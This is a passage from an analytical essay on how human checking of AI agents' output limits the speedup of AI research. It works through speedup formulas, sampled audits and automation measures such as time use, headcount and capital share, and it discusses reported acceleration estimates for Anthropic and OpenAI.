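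speedup = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/a).

Suppose a project used to take 1,000 hours of human work, and checking the AI's version takes 50 hours. Even if the AI did everything else instantly, the speedup could not exceed 1,000 / 50, or 20-fold. If checking took 10 hours, the limit would be 100-fold.

| Checking as a share of original labour | AI does the rest 10 times faster | 100 times faster | In no time |
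|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.5% | 9.6 | 67 | 200 |

When AI is ten times faster than people, reducing human checking from 5% to 1% of the work raises the speedup by about a third. Once the AI's part takes no time, the same reduction makes the project five times faster. Verification labour therefore matters more as agents improve.

Hiring more reviewers can shorten a project but doesn't remove the limit on output per person. If ten reviewers could divide the 50 hours equally, they would finish in five hours, but the lab would still get only 20 times as much work from each hour of human labour.

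Sampling can raise that limit. If people checked one result in ten, their work would fall from 5% to 0.5% of the original labour, and the maximum speedup would rise from 20 to 200. A fixed-size sample can raise it further, because the number of audits needed to establish an error rate hardly depends on how many results the agents produce. Suppose each result once took 20 hours of work and now takes one hour to check. If people who catch every error audited 300 results and found none, the rule of three would put the error rate below 1%. Those 300 hours would limit the speedup to about 67 if the agents produced 1,000 results, and to about 6,700 if they produced 100,000.

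However, sampling corrects only the errors in the sample, so it can replace full review only if the lab can tolerate the errors in everything else. It also changes what people contribute. If the lab removed its auditors, its output might be just as good the next day and suffer only later, when a new model started making more mistakes and nobody noticed.

Faster labour also doesn't translate directly into faster AI progress, because experiments need computing power too. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a labour speedup of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that fivefold would be enough. A lab that spends 5% of the original labour on checking can't speed up its labour more than 20-fold. It could therefore double its progress with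 every result still reviewed if the lower guess is right, but not through faster labour alone if Anthropic is right.

### Measuring verification labour

Chan and colleagues propose several measures of automation that a company could track without removing anyone. The most useful for this question is how researchers spend their time. Software would sort their on-screen activity into categories, with reviewing AI output separate from writing code, designing experiments and giving agents instructions. At the lab with 20 reviewers, nearly all the time would count as review. But the software couldn't detect whether someone was reading carefully, and it wouldn't record any thinking done away from the computer.

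Headcount is easier to collect but harder to interpret. The number of researchers may not fall as AI takes over. It could stay high or even rise while people are still the bottleneck, because AI makes each person's remaining work more valuable. Headcount also wouldn't change if a lab replaced 100 experimenters with 100 reviewers.

The third measure is the capital share, which is the percentage of research spending that goes on computing:

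capital share = (computing costs for R&D / total R&D spending) × 100.

Suppose a lab spends $900 million on computing, $90 million on staff and $10 million on everything else, for a capital share of 90%. If AI let the lab halve its spending on staff, the share would rise to about 94%. If the lab instead kept all its staff and doubled its spending on computing to train larger models, the share would rise to about 95%. A rise in the capital share therefore doesn't show whether AI has replaced staff or the lab has bought more computing. The share also doesn't distinguish a reviewer's salary from an experimenter's.

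All of these measures could miss the most important change. Chan and colleagues point out that a lab might automate almost everything and still wait for people to do one remaining task. Automating that task could greatly speed up progress while barely changing the measures. In the earlier example, reducing human checking from ten hours to one would save only nine of the project's original 1,000 hours but raise the maximum speedup from 100-fold to 1,000-fold.

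### Progress at Anthropic and OpenAI

Research can speed up a lot while people still supervise it. Anthropic is an example, if METR is right that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the work behind that estimate. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

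The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where checking is easiest.

Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's figures a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI alone. None of Anthropic's work was at level 5 on the company's index in August, so a milestone based on the pace of progress could arrive well before one that requires research to continue without people.

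Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is hard to reconcile with Wilmers and colleagues' finding, published three weeks earlier, that human attention was limiting what Anthropic got from its agents. Both could be right if attention limits everyday output more than progress on models, or if the company can hand more of the reviewing to AI. Mowshowitz says Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of various bottlenecks, so outsiders can't easily tell whether either explanation holds.

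OpenAI includes human supervision in the definitions of its milestones. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

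OpenAI's researchers were doing more than approving finished work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents logged 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour. But more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The figure doesn't show how many would have failed without help, but it suggests that without these people OpenAI would have lost guidance as well as checking.

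OpenAI's next goal is to have an automated AI researcher, which it describes as working under human supervision, by March 2028. It could meet that goal with people still approving every result, which would put the work at level 4 on Epoch AI's scale. Whether the work also met Cotra's definition of full automation would depend on how much progress slowed without those people.
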